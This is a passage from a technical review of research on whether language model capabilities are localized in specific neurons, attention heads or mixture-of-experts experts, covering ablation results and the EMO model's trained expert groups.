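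Swapping more neurons does more damage, and the damage is less selective. When the share of swapped neurons in the same model rose from 0.1% to 5%, the loss within a domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the loss in other domains rose from 2.0 to 16.6. The overlap between tasks also became less domain-specific, at 14.1% within a domain and 10.2% across domains for the top 5% of neurons. Some of that convergence is inevitable, because larger sets overlap more by chance, but it also suggests that the specialized neurons are a small group and that many others are widely shared.

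Two controls make it unlikely that the pattern comes only from the wording of the tasks. Measures of the prompts' similarity in vocabulary and meaning recovered the four domains much less well than the neurons did, scoring at most 0.39 against 0.78. The same analysis of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. GPT-2 small can do the grammar tasks but fails at most of the others, usually by preferring the same answer to both prompts of a pair. Separating the kinds of reasoning therefore needs a model that can solve the tasks, though this control can't show whether a model that can barely solve them would be enough.

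### Five attention heads

Attention heads are larger units than neurons, and a model has far fewer of them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that a capability depends on most. The obvious method is to ablate each head in turn, select the one whose removal reduces accuracy the most, and repeat the search for the next. Choosing five heads this way takes 5,120 evaluations of Llama-3.1-8B.

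Bair and colleagues instead ablated random subsets of heads, usually in 100 to 200 different combinations, and recorded the model's accuracy y each time. They then looked for one number xⱼ per head that would explain the results:

yᵢ ≈ β₀ + Σ xⱼ

The sum runs over the heads ablated in run i, and β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model. Because there are far more heads than runs, many sets of numbers would fit. The researchers used Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the numbers, which sets most of them to zero. Removing the heads with the most negative numbers lowers accuracy the most.

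The method assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. This assumption fails when heads can replace one another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes "backup" heads, which start doing a task only after other heads fail.

The table shows what happened when Bair and colleagues set the output of the five chosen heads to zero. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and MBPP is a set of short programming exercises.

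| Model | Change on GSM8K (points) | Change on MBPP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −40.8 | −10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 | −11.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −31.7 | −49.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −60.5 | −34.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −23.3 | −36.0 |

In all twelve cases, the average score on four general tests fell by less than four points. With heads chosen using GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's score also fell by 60.2 points on a separate set of arithmetic problems, so the heads are not tied to one dataset. Two of that model's heads account for most of its drop on GSM8K. Earlier work on its arithmetic had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

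Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize capabilities more strongly. Their results support this for the Llama models, at least up to 3 billion parameters for mathematics, but not for the Qwen models, the largest of which lost the least on GSM8K. Results for other abilities were noisy. For example, removing the heads for swearing lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's score by an average of 32.6 points over three repetitions, with a standard deviation of 30.2.

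The heads are necessary for normal performance but far from sufficient, since the model did poorly when the researchers kept a task's heads and ablated most of the others. They also found a few "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, that almost everything depends on. Removing one of these from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general tests. The model then repeated sentences, or answered every programming exercise with the same function for testing whether a number is prime.

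Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, tested whether removing attention heads can make a model better at a task. They used one set of examples to choose up to three heads and a separate set to measure the effect of removing them. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, accuracy rose on all four tests, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain took SmolLM3 from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic. Some of the smaller gains could be noise, since a gain of 1.6 points on a programming test of 500 exercises is only eight exercises.

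They also proved, for a simplified attention model with three heads, that ordinary training can produce such heads. The model learns two tasks that share an input U. Task A should ignore U, and task B should multiply it by a number a. U alone does not show which task applies, so the best compromise is to multiply it by a/2, which gives each task an average squared error of a²/4. Many arrangements of the three heads achieve this compromise, but training from very small random weights puts almost all the processing of each input into a single head, which depends on the starting weights. The head that handles U handles neither of the other two inputs with probability (2/3)², or 4/9. In that case, removing the head reduces the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to a².

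Nguyen and colleagues say that this is one possible mechanism and that they have not shown that it operates in language models. It still matters for interpreting a damage matrix, because ablating a head can leave performance on a task unchanged, or even improve it, although the head influenced every answer. In the proof, the head is localized but the two tasks are still entangled, because both use the head and require it to do different things.

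### Languages separate, academic subjects barely do

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, measured each feed-forward neuron's average activity in each of four domains, then divided each average by the sum of the four to get that domain's share. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% in every domain. They counted a neuron as selective if one domain had a share above 60%.

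They applied this test to 939,008 neurons in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and Python code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons were selective. When the domains were groups of academic subjects (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), no neurons were selective. In each model, 99% of neurons had a top share of 38.8% or less.

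The researchers then zeroed the 2% of neurons most closely tied to each domain and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing an equal number of random neurons. For the languages and code, the damage was almost entirely confined to the domain whose neurons were zeroed. The loss on that domain rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 in the three models, while the average change in the other domains was between −0.06 and +0.01. A rise of 1.82 means that the model gives the correct next token about a sixth of the probability it gave before, and a rise of 3.37 means about one twenty-ninth.

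For the academic subjects, removing the neurons tied to one subject lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 0.121 to 0.181 "accuracy points", against 0.031 to 0.076 on the other subjects. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless describe the matrices as flat. These figures are almost certainly fractions rather than percentages, because the test had about 1,000 questions and a loss of 0.121% would be about one question. If so, the models lost 12 to 18 percentage points on the target subject and 3 to 8 on the others. The loss was substantial but only modestly selective, with ratios no higher than 2.4. Removing the neurons tied to elementary science reduced accuracy on every subject, which suggests that they support question answering in general.

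A simple classifier could still identify a question's subject from the models' activity with over 85% accuracy. The models therefore represent the subject without reserving neurons for it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese text and Python code use different tokens from English text, so they affect different neurons during training, while questions about cells and about equations share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it because the researchers did not vary the training data. Training small models on artificial languages that share more or fewer tokens could test it.

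A neuron's label can also be misleading, because deleting a "code module" can damage a model's mathematics too. Zeroing the neurons tied to code lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did, even though GSM8K's problems are in English. These numbers are uncertain, since the test used only 150 problems and zeroing random neurons changed the score by between −8.0 and +5.3 points. But the effect was large in all three models, and it agrees with the finding by Han and colleagues that arithmetic and code share many neurons.

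### Distinct neurons, interleaved weights

The sets of neurons for different languages barely overlap. The top 2% of neurons had an IoU of at most 0.003 for every pair of domains. The sets are nevertheless scattered among one another in every layer's weight matrices. Armstrong and colleagues found this when they tried to compress the models by storing the less important weights with fewer digits, a technique that works on groups of 128 neighbouring neurons. They looked for groups without selective neurons but found none in any of the three models. This is expected with scattering, because if 12% of neurons are selective and lie in random positions, the chance that a group of 128 contains none of them is 0.88¹²⁸, or about 8 in 100 million.

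This is possible because the order of the neurons within a layer does not affect what the layer computes. Each neuron has one row in the matrix that reads from the residual stream and one column in the matrix that writes back to it, and the layer adds up what all its neurons write. In a layer of six neurons, numbers 1, 3 and 6 might respond to Chinese and the rest to English. If someone moves 1, 3 and 6 to the front in both matrices, the layer computes the same function and the Chinese neurons form a single block. Interleaving therefore hinders compression but not ablation, which requires only a list of the neurons.

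However, sorting the neurons by language would not make the model structurally modular, because Chinese and English neurons would still read from and write to the same residual stream. A later neuron of either kind can use what an earlier neuron of the other kind wrote. If the languages are functional modules, they resemble the six-neuron network's two tasks, which used separate weights in a fully connected graph.

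### Capabilities spread across layers

Neurons and heads may be the wrong units altogether. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, argue that a single component often serves several capabilities and that a single capability often uses many components. They represent a capability as a small change to many of the model's weight matrices at once:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is an original matrix, α is a scaling constant, B is a tall matrix with r columns, and A is a wide matrix with r rows. With r = 2, the change can affect the layer's output in only two directions. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, 4,000 numbers describe a change that can alter all million weights.

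Fu and colleagues trained A and B to make the model equally likely to choose a correct and an incorrect answer on one task, while penalizing any effect on ordinary text. On Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell by 0.20 on translation, 0.21 on common-sense reasoning and 0.43 on working out who received an object in a sentence. The average score over 24 other tasks started at 0.50 and stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. Eight methods that found important components and then added noise to them did worse. On the sentence task, one of them reduced the score on the other tasks to 0.04.

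These results show that training can reduce one capability with little harm to the rest, which is part of the definition of functional modularity. They are weaker evidence about how the model stores the capability. The training searches for any change that lowers the score, so it may build something that blocks the answer instead of finding the weights that produce it. The same worry applied to weight masks, and Csordás and colleagues tested for it. Fu and colleagues accept that their two directions need not be the unique or the smallest cause. The weaker results with r = 4 and r = 8 must come from the training procedure, because a change with r = 8 can include any change with r = 2, but Fu and colleagues take them as a sign that capabilities occupy few directions. The test sets were also small. They describe using 20 to 40 questions for most tasks, so a drop of 0.20 is a difference of four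 to eight questions.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied larger units and also found that skills were spread out. They linked the components of Llama-family models to skills through the datasets that each component affected, then grouped components with similar skills. The groups had distinct mixtures of skills but did not match standard categories such as memory or social cognition. Training only the group that matched a skill changed its weights more than training an equal number of random components, but gave no clear gain in accuracy. Training all the components worked best. The training results are indirect evidence, because the best components to train for a skill need not be the ones that already perform it.

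### What a partial drop shows

Most of these experiments lower a model's score but don't reduce it to zero. Llama-3.1-8B's loss of 40.6 points on GSM8K shows that its normal performance depends on five heads, but not that it can no longer do mathematics. It still solves some problems, and it may now fail others only because it is missing a small step, such as reading the second number in a sum.

Even when a model scores no better than guessing on a test, it may still have the knowledge being tested. Bair and colleagues tried to find heads for hazardous knowledge, using a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity called WMDP. In the two smallest Llama models, removing a single head lowered the WMDP score to almost the 25% expected from guessing. It did the same to the score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects from law to physics. One head is unlikely to hold all that knowledge.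 Bair and colleagues think it helps the model handle the format of the questions, so the knowledge probably stayed in the model even though that kind of test could no longer detect it. Llama-3.1-8B did seem to have heads for hazardous subjects, but they overlapped between subjects, and no method the researchers tried produced a large drop in score.

The method of switching units off adds another ambiguity. Hanna and colleagues point out that neurons are seldom at exactly zero in normal use, so zeroing them can give later layers input unlike any they received in training. Accuracy may then fall because of the unusual input, regardless of what the neurons did. Armstrong and colleagues used zeroing but allowed for this by subtracting the effect of zeroing random neurons. Bair and colleagues also used zeroing, and relied on the general tests to show that the model still worked.

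### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how finely researchers divide capabilities. Han and colleagues compared different kinds of operation, such as adding numbers and judging feelings, while the academic subjects that Armstrong and colleagues compared differ mainly in topic. The two sets of results are also more consistent than the studies' main conclusions suggest. Of the three kinds of reasoning in Han and colleagues' study, physical and social reasoning separated least. Their tasks shared 2.7 and 2.9 times as many neurons within the domain as outside it, compared with 4.6 times for formal reasoning. The physical and social tasks are both written in everyday English prose, where Armstrong and colleagues would expect little separation.

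How researchers choose the neurons also matters. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, picked units by activity, as neuroscientists do with brain scans. They compared each model's activity on stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs, and on hard and easy sums, then zeroed the 1% of units whose activity differed most in each comparison. Across 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, this did no more damage to the matching tasks than zeroing random units. Zeroing the units chosen with sums hurt reasoning about beliefs more than zeroing the units chosen with the belief stories.

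Han and colleagues studied four of the same models and found separate neurons in them, so model size cannot explain the difference. Selection by activity is the most likely reason, though the two groups also measured different units (whole-layer outputs versus feed-forward neurons), and Jamaa and colleagues had only ten stories of each kind. Armstrong and colleagues concede that activity may miss neurons that matter, and attribution might have found some for academic subjects. But their activity-based method worked very well for languages, so it seems to fail mainly when two domains activate the same neurons to similar degrees.

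A selection method can also produce separate groups by design. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of Qwen2.5 models into groups with an algorithm that rewards both joint activity within a group and clear differences between groups. The groups may be useful for interpreting the models, but their separation is not independent evidence of modules.

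The effect of model size is harder to judge. Armstrong and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues tested models with at least 24 billion. In the smaller models, the damage from removing language neurons grew with size, but each model came from a different family, so size was not the only difference between them. Among the six larger models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them shows no trend with size. It was 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, 5.9 for one of the models with 32 billion, and 4.3 at 123 billion. If size matters, it probably matters most among models too small to solve the tasks reliably.

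The studies also tend to exclude shared parts when looking for specialized ones. Comparing minimal pairs subtracts what both prompts need. Bair and colleagues removed the universal heads from their lists before measuring how specific the rest were. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because removing them harms every domain. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) isolated task-specific neurons by first discarding those that were influential in all seven of its tasks. These steps are reasonable for finding specialized parts, but the results show how separate those parts are from one another and give little indication of how much of each capability lies in the excluded parts.

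The measured overlap between domains depends on the kind of component. *RACE* (2026) selected the most important 1% of units for each of three domains: reasoning, code generation and general text. Of all the attention-layer units selected, 26.4% were common to the three domains, compared with 8.5% of the feed-forward neurons selected. Han and colleagues studied only feed-forward neurons, where sharing seems to be lowest.

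One set of experiments could distinguish these explanations. The Qwen2.5 models in these studies range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Researchers could choose tasks that models of every size can solve, group the tasks both by academic subject and by kind of reasoning, and select neurons for each group both by activity and by attribution. They would then ablate every set of neurons in the same way, with random neurons from the same layers as a control. If academic subjects separated in the smallest model under attribution, the earlier result came from selecting by activity. If they separated only in the larger models, size would be the cause. If they never separated, the subjects are probably too similar for a model to develop separate neurons for each.

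The researchers could check how many shared neurons the minimal pairs miss by repeating the attribution with an unrelated passage in place of each near-identical prompt. Neurons for parsing and general knowledge would then activate differently on the two prompts and could receive high scores. If the overlap between domains rose sharply, each domain would share many of the neurons it needs with the others.

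## Are the experts in a mixture-of-experts model functional modules?

The experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model are mostly not functional modules. They are separate blocks by design, but ordinary training gives most of them a mixture of narrow, unrelated jobs, and almost everything the model does depends on very few of them. One research team has trained a model in which a small group of experts can handle a subject without the others, but the team has not tested whether the others could handle that subject too.

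### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In each layer of an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

The router is a matrix W with one row per expert. Multiplying W by the token's activity in the residual stream, x, gives each expert a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

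p = softmax(Wx)

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest p and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its p. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write the result as

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x) + S(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the sum runs over the k chosen experts, and S is a shared expert, which processes every token. Suppose a layer has three routed experts, k is 2, and the router gives a token the numbers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The layer computes 0.6E₁(x) + 0.3E₂(x) + S(x) and does not run the third expert. Real layers have more experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 in each of its 48 layers and runs eight per layer for each token.

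Without further pressure, training tends to collapse onto a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers often add a load-balancing penalty to the loss:

L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of routed experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average p the router gives that expert. With 100 experts and each token sent to one of them, perfectly even use makes every f and P equal to 0.01, so the penalty is 100 × 100 × 0.0001 = 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with near certainty, the penalty is close to 100.

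Experts are the clearest example of built-in blocks. Filan and colleagues had to search for groups of neurons in image classifiers, and most of the connection weight ran between the groups they found. Within an MoE layer, no weight connects neurons in different experts, and preventing the router from choosing an expert removes it. Experts in different layers can still depend heavily on each other, because every expert receives the output of all earlier layers through the residual stream.

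### What every token still shares

Deleting experts leaves many parameters in place, including the embeddings, attention layers, routers, output layer and any shared experts, all of which process every token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines DeepSeek models, which have shared experts, and Qwen3 and Mixtral, which have none. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has an ordinary feed-forward network in its first layer.

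These shared parameters can be a small part of the total. The EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion for any one token, so at least 13 billion must be in experts. But the shared part still matters to every answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, attention heads like the five that Bair and colleagues found to be responsible for much of Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical ability would lie outside every expert.

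Some routed experts are also shared in practice. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues examined three models on the academic test MMLU and found a small "standing committee" of experts that received most of the routing weight in every subject, even in models that already had shared experts. These experts are therefore poor candidates for modules devoted to one subject, though their heavy use does not prove that a model needs them.

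### What the router responds to

Because the router only multiplies by a matrix, two tokens with similar activity must get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, build their account on this fact. In its simplest form, for two tokens with activity x₁ and x₂, it is

‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any input. They prove a tighter version that counts only the directions in which the activity varies most. The converse does not hold. Tokens with very different activity can get the same scores, since the router ignores any difference that its weights do not pick up. Measurements on five models showed both patterns. Any specialization therefore comes from how the model has already arranged its activity, and explaining what the experts do is at least as hard as explaining that arrangement.

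In a standard MoE model, routing often follows the type of word. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents by how a standard model routed them. The groups had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles", and each document's tokens were scattered over many groups. A question about chemistry would therefore probably share most of its experts with a question about history. In a model that handles images as well as text, *MoEMB* (2026) found that routing depended much more on the type of input, such as photographs or plain text, than on the task. The separation by input type faded in the deeper layers.

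Load balancing also discourages experts from specialising by subject. Suppose every token's activity is μ + ξ, where μ is shared by all the tokens and ξ is specific to each one. The router's scores are then Wμ + Wξ. If Wμ is larger for some experts, it raises their scores for every token, and the experts are used unevenly. To keep use even, training has to make Wμ nearly equal for all the experts. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax nor the ranking, so the router ends up ignoring what the tokens have in common.

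This matters most when developers calculate the penalty over a few documents at a time, because those tokens may share a subject. If a batch contains only chemistry, using the experts evenly requires spreading the chemistry over all of them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think this may explain an earlier finding that balancing over small batches removes specialization by topic. They did not train a model to check this, but two models built without the penalty showed no sign of suppressing the shared direction. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) make the same argument about small batches in *RouterInterp*, and Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) also warn in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that balancing losses can reduce specialization.

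To look for patterns that a person would expect, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also recorded which experts three MoE models activated on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions. Two solutions to the same question by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than two solutions to different questions by the same model. This is limited evidence against experts that specialize in mathematics, because every text was mathematical and the shared 60% could include experts that mathematics always uses. It does show that the writing model's style affects routing as much as the content of the question.

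They also found that the measured effect of ablating experts can depend on whether the test text includes answers. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a hard exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated an identical set of experts while the model was reading them. The sets diverged once the model began to write its answer. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those most active on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when the text included answers. Testing the model only on reading would therefore have made the other 20 experts in each layer look dispensable. The effect may be limited to models that begin every answer in a fixed format, since a model that doesn't do this showed nothing comparable.

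### Several narrow jobs per expert

Other researchers have found experts with jobs that a person can describe. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, examined hundreds of experts in three models. A language model summed up each expert's job in one sentence, based on the 20 passages in which the expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream. A second language model then read ten passages in which the expert was active and ten in which it was not, and judged which ones fitted the description. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 counts both misses and false alarms, and is 1 when there are none.

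The experts' tasks were narrow. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and another closes brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. A few experts came closer to covering a domain, such as one that works mainly on patents and legal documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than broad domains.

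They support this by comparing the tokens that each expert promotes with the average for its layer. Experts in late layers looked far more distinctive when the researchers divided the vocabulary into 5,000 groups than when they divided it into 10. Part of that gap comes from the method, because a finer division nearly always reveals more difference. The descriptions themselves are stronger evidence.

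To test whether the experts affect the output, Herbst and colleagues wrote sentences in which a given expert should help to predict a particular word. For example, in "the elephant in the room", an expert that completes idioms should raise the probability of "room". They tested 30 experts on 20 sentences each and ranked every expert in the layer by its direct contribution to the target word. In most cases the predicted expert ranked first or in the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The comparison with control sentences is stronger evidence, since the router didn't choose the expert at all in 80% of those. The researchers didn't remove any experts in this test, so another expert might have supplied the word equally well.

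Lasy and colleagues measured how specialized individual experts are. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a short list of features, each ideally standing for one idea. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert specialized in a single domain, its 20 features would fall into one group. They fell into 11.3 groups on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Twenty features sorted at random would cover about 16.6 groups, so the experts are somewhat coherent but far from specializing in a single domain.

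Lasy and colleagues offer a reason why training might group unrelated subjects in one expert. Subjects that rarely appear together can use the same neurons without much interference, while closely related subjects tend to appear in the same text and would interfere with each other. If that is right, an expert that handles chemistry typically also handles something quite unlike chemistry, and deleting the expert harms both.

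These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the 20 passages where its output was largest, which identifies its strongest function. Lasy and colleagues examined everything that best predicts whether the router chooses the expert, which also captures its other functions. An accurate label such as "closes brackets in LaTeX" can therefore leave out most of what an expert does, and deleting the expert because of its label would also remove those other functions.

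Sequences of experts may also be a better unit of analysis than single experts. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* followed tokens through successive layers and found that the sequence of experts had a clearer meaning than any one of them. For example, a colon took different paths depending on whether it separated hours from minutes, introduced a list or marked the type of a variable in code. A path can be specific to one use even when every expert on it has many uses. This makes it harder to remove a capability, because deleting the experts on one path also breaks all the other paths that pass through them.

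### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts. They scored each neuron by the size of what it added to the residual stream over a set of texts:

I = √( Σ (p·a)² ) · ‖w‖

Here p is the routing weight of the neuron's expert for a token, a is the neuron's activity, w is the vector of the neuron's output weights, and the sum runs over all tokens. A neuron scores zero on any token that the router doesn't send to its expert.

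They did this in six models, using text from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and took the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text. Depending on the model, two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random selection. The models therefore have neurons that are partly specialised for particular domains. Some of this separation was to be expected, since Armstrong and colleagues had found that Chinese and code separate easily from English prose in ordinary transformers.

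These neurons are spread unevenly across experts but are not confined to a few dedicated ones. Zhou and colleagues counted the neurons that made the list for exactly one domain, then identified the experts that held more than their share of them. For each domain, these experts made up 13–23% of the total and held 66–83% of the exclusive neurons. The router also sent them more text from that domain than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same experts contained neurons for other domains, and on average only 28–40% of a domain's top neurons were exclusive to it. Such experts would look like specialists in a comparison of routing between subjects and like generalists in a list of everything they process, which partly explains why earlier studies disagreed.

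The top neurons depended on a text's format as well as its subject. For the same subject, the top neurons for multiple-choice questions and for free-form text overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format. A list of "medicine neurons" drawn from an exam would therefore miss most of the top neurons for free-form text about medicine. Bair and colleagues ran into a similar problem in the earlier attempt to locate hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test.

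Scores based on activity can mislead about what a model needs, as the experiments on selective neurons in image classifiers showed. Zhou and colleagues' scores did better than selectivity, since they report that ablating a domain's top neurons confirmed that the models rely on them. The causal evidence is less favourable to treating whole experts as modules. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) studied Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The study recorded where the router sent different kinds of text, fixed its analysis in advance and then ablated experts. The ablations did not support most of the apparent modularity.

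### Three experts out of 6,144

Su and colleagues found that a few experts matter more than all the others. They removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B by skipping them whenever the router chose them, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 9 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Removing the three experts raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing three others at random left it at 8.71, and removing three random experts from the same layers made no difference either. The team called such critical experts "super experts" and found them in every model they examined.

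| Model | Super experts removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | After removing as many random experts | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 | 89.6 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 37.8 | 9.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 3.86 | 57.3 | 24.3 |

The damage was worse when the models reasoned at length before answering. Removing experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced its accuracy on 500 hard mathematics problems from 88% to 1.4%. Removing 10 of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts reduced its accuracy on the same problems from 97.6% to 4.0%. In nearly every response, the damaged models repeated themselves until they reached the output limit.

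Super experts act on the first token of a text. The router gives them very high scores for that token, and they write very large values to the residual stream. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest output values of the three super experts were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert exceeded 64. These values mark the first token as an attention sink, a token that receives most of the attention from later heads even though it carries little meaning. A common explanation is that each head's attention must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, its attention goes to one where it has little effect. Removing the super experts cut the attention on the first token by about 90% and distorted the attention pattern in every later layer.

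The same experts stood out in English web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code, both before and after chat training, so they are part of the models' general processing. They probably contain little knowledge or reasoning themselves, but the models' general competence depends on them.

The three experts also show how a damage matrix can mislead. Removing them lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by 47 points on grade-school mathematics but only 7 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense. The difference may arise simply because general damage harms long calculations more than single-step questions, but an experimenter who tested only those two tasks might conclude that the three experts were a mathematics module. The opposite error is also possible. The model is robust to losing ordinary experts, since random removals did almost nothing, but an experimenter who tried only random removals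 might conclude that it is robust to losing any experts.

### EMO: training groups of experts to work alone

Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO, an MoE model, so that its experts would form usable groups. Earlier projects had sorted the training data into domains such as mathematics and code and trained separate experts on each, which requires someone to choose the domains and label the data. EMO relies on a weaker signal, that the words in one document usually concern the same subject. For each document, the router chooses a pool of d experts, and all the document's tokens must use experts from that pool.

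If pₜ is the router's list of numbers for token t and the document has T tokens, the pool D is the d experts with the highest average:

D = Top-d( (1/T) Σ pₜ )

The numbers for experts outside the pool become zero, and the layer rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ pₜ(j), summed over the experts j in D

Each token then uses its top k experts by p̂. Suppose a layer has four experts whose averages over a document are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with d = 2 and k = 1. The pool is the first two experts. A preposition in the document might have the numbers 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so a standard model would send it to the third expert. EMO sends it to the second, with a weight of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The third expert can't become the preposition specialist for every document, because most pools won't include it.

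If the pool size d equals k, every token in a document uses the same experts, and if d equals the total number of routed experts, EMO becomes a standard MoE model. When the researchers fixed d at 32, the model worked well with 32 experts and worse with other numbers, so they drew d at random for each document, from 8 up to the total number of routed experts.

Load balancing was also difficult. When the load-balancing penalty was computed over a few documents, it pushed each document's tokens onto many experts while the pool confined them to a few, and training became unstable. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead measured how often each expert was used across all the processors training in parallel, which covers many more documents. Balance then requires different documents to use different experts, but each document can still be limited to a few.

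The baseline model had the same architecture, with 127 routed experts and one shared expert per layer and eight routed experts used per token. It was trained on the same trillion tokens of text, and only the training objective differed. For each subject, the researchers ranked the experts in every layer by average routing probability on sample questions, kept the top ones and discarded the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

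| Model and experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MoE, all 128 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO, all 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| EMO, 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| EMO, 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| EMO, 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

With 25% of the experts kept, EMO lost about 1 point on the academic subjects and the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5% kept, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. Since guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a 15-point loss would leave the standard model barely better than chance. The full EMO model matched the standard one on MMLU but was 0.8 to 1.9 points behind on the other four sets of tests, so the constraint may slightly reduce performance. Both models are weak by current standards, and GSM8K scores of around 12% are weak evidence about mathematical reasoning.

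Several checks support the main result. Groups of randomly chosen experts soon dropped to chance as they shrank, so EMO's success depended on choosing the right experts. A more elaborate method of choosing experts helped the standard model only when it kept many of them, which suggests that the standard model has no small self-sufficient groups. Five sample questions were enough to choose a good group for EMO. In versions trained on less data, a group of 32 EMO experts matched or beat a standard model built with only 32 experts.

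EMO's routing also followed subjects, unlike the standard model's. Its token groups had descriptions such as "health, medical & wellness" and "news reporting", and most of a document's tokens fell into the same group. The researchers then compared expert use across 24 subject categories in 20 million web documents. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

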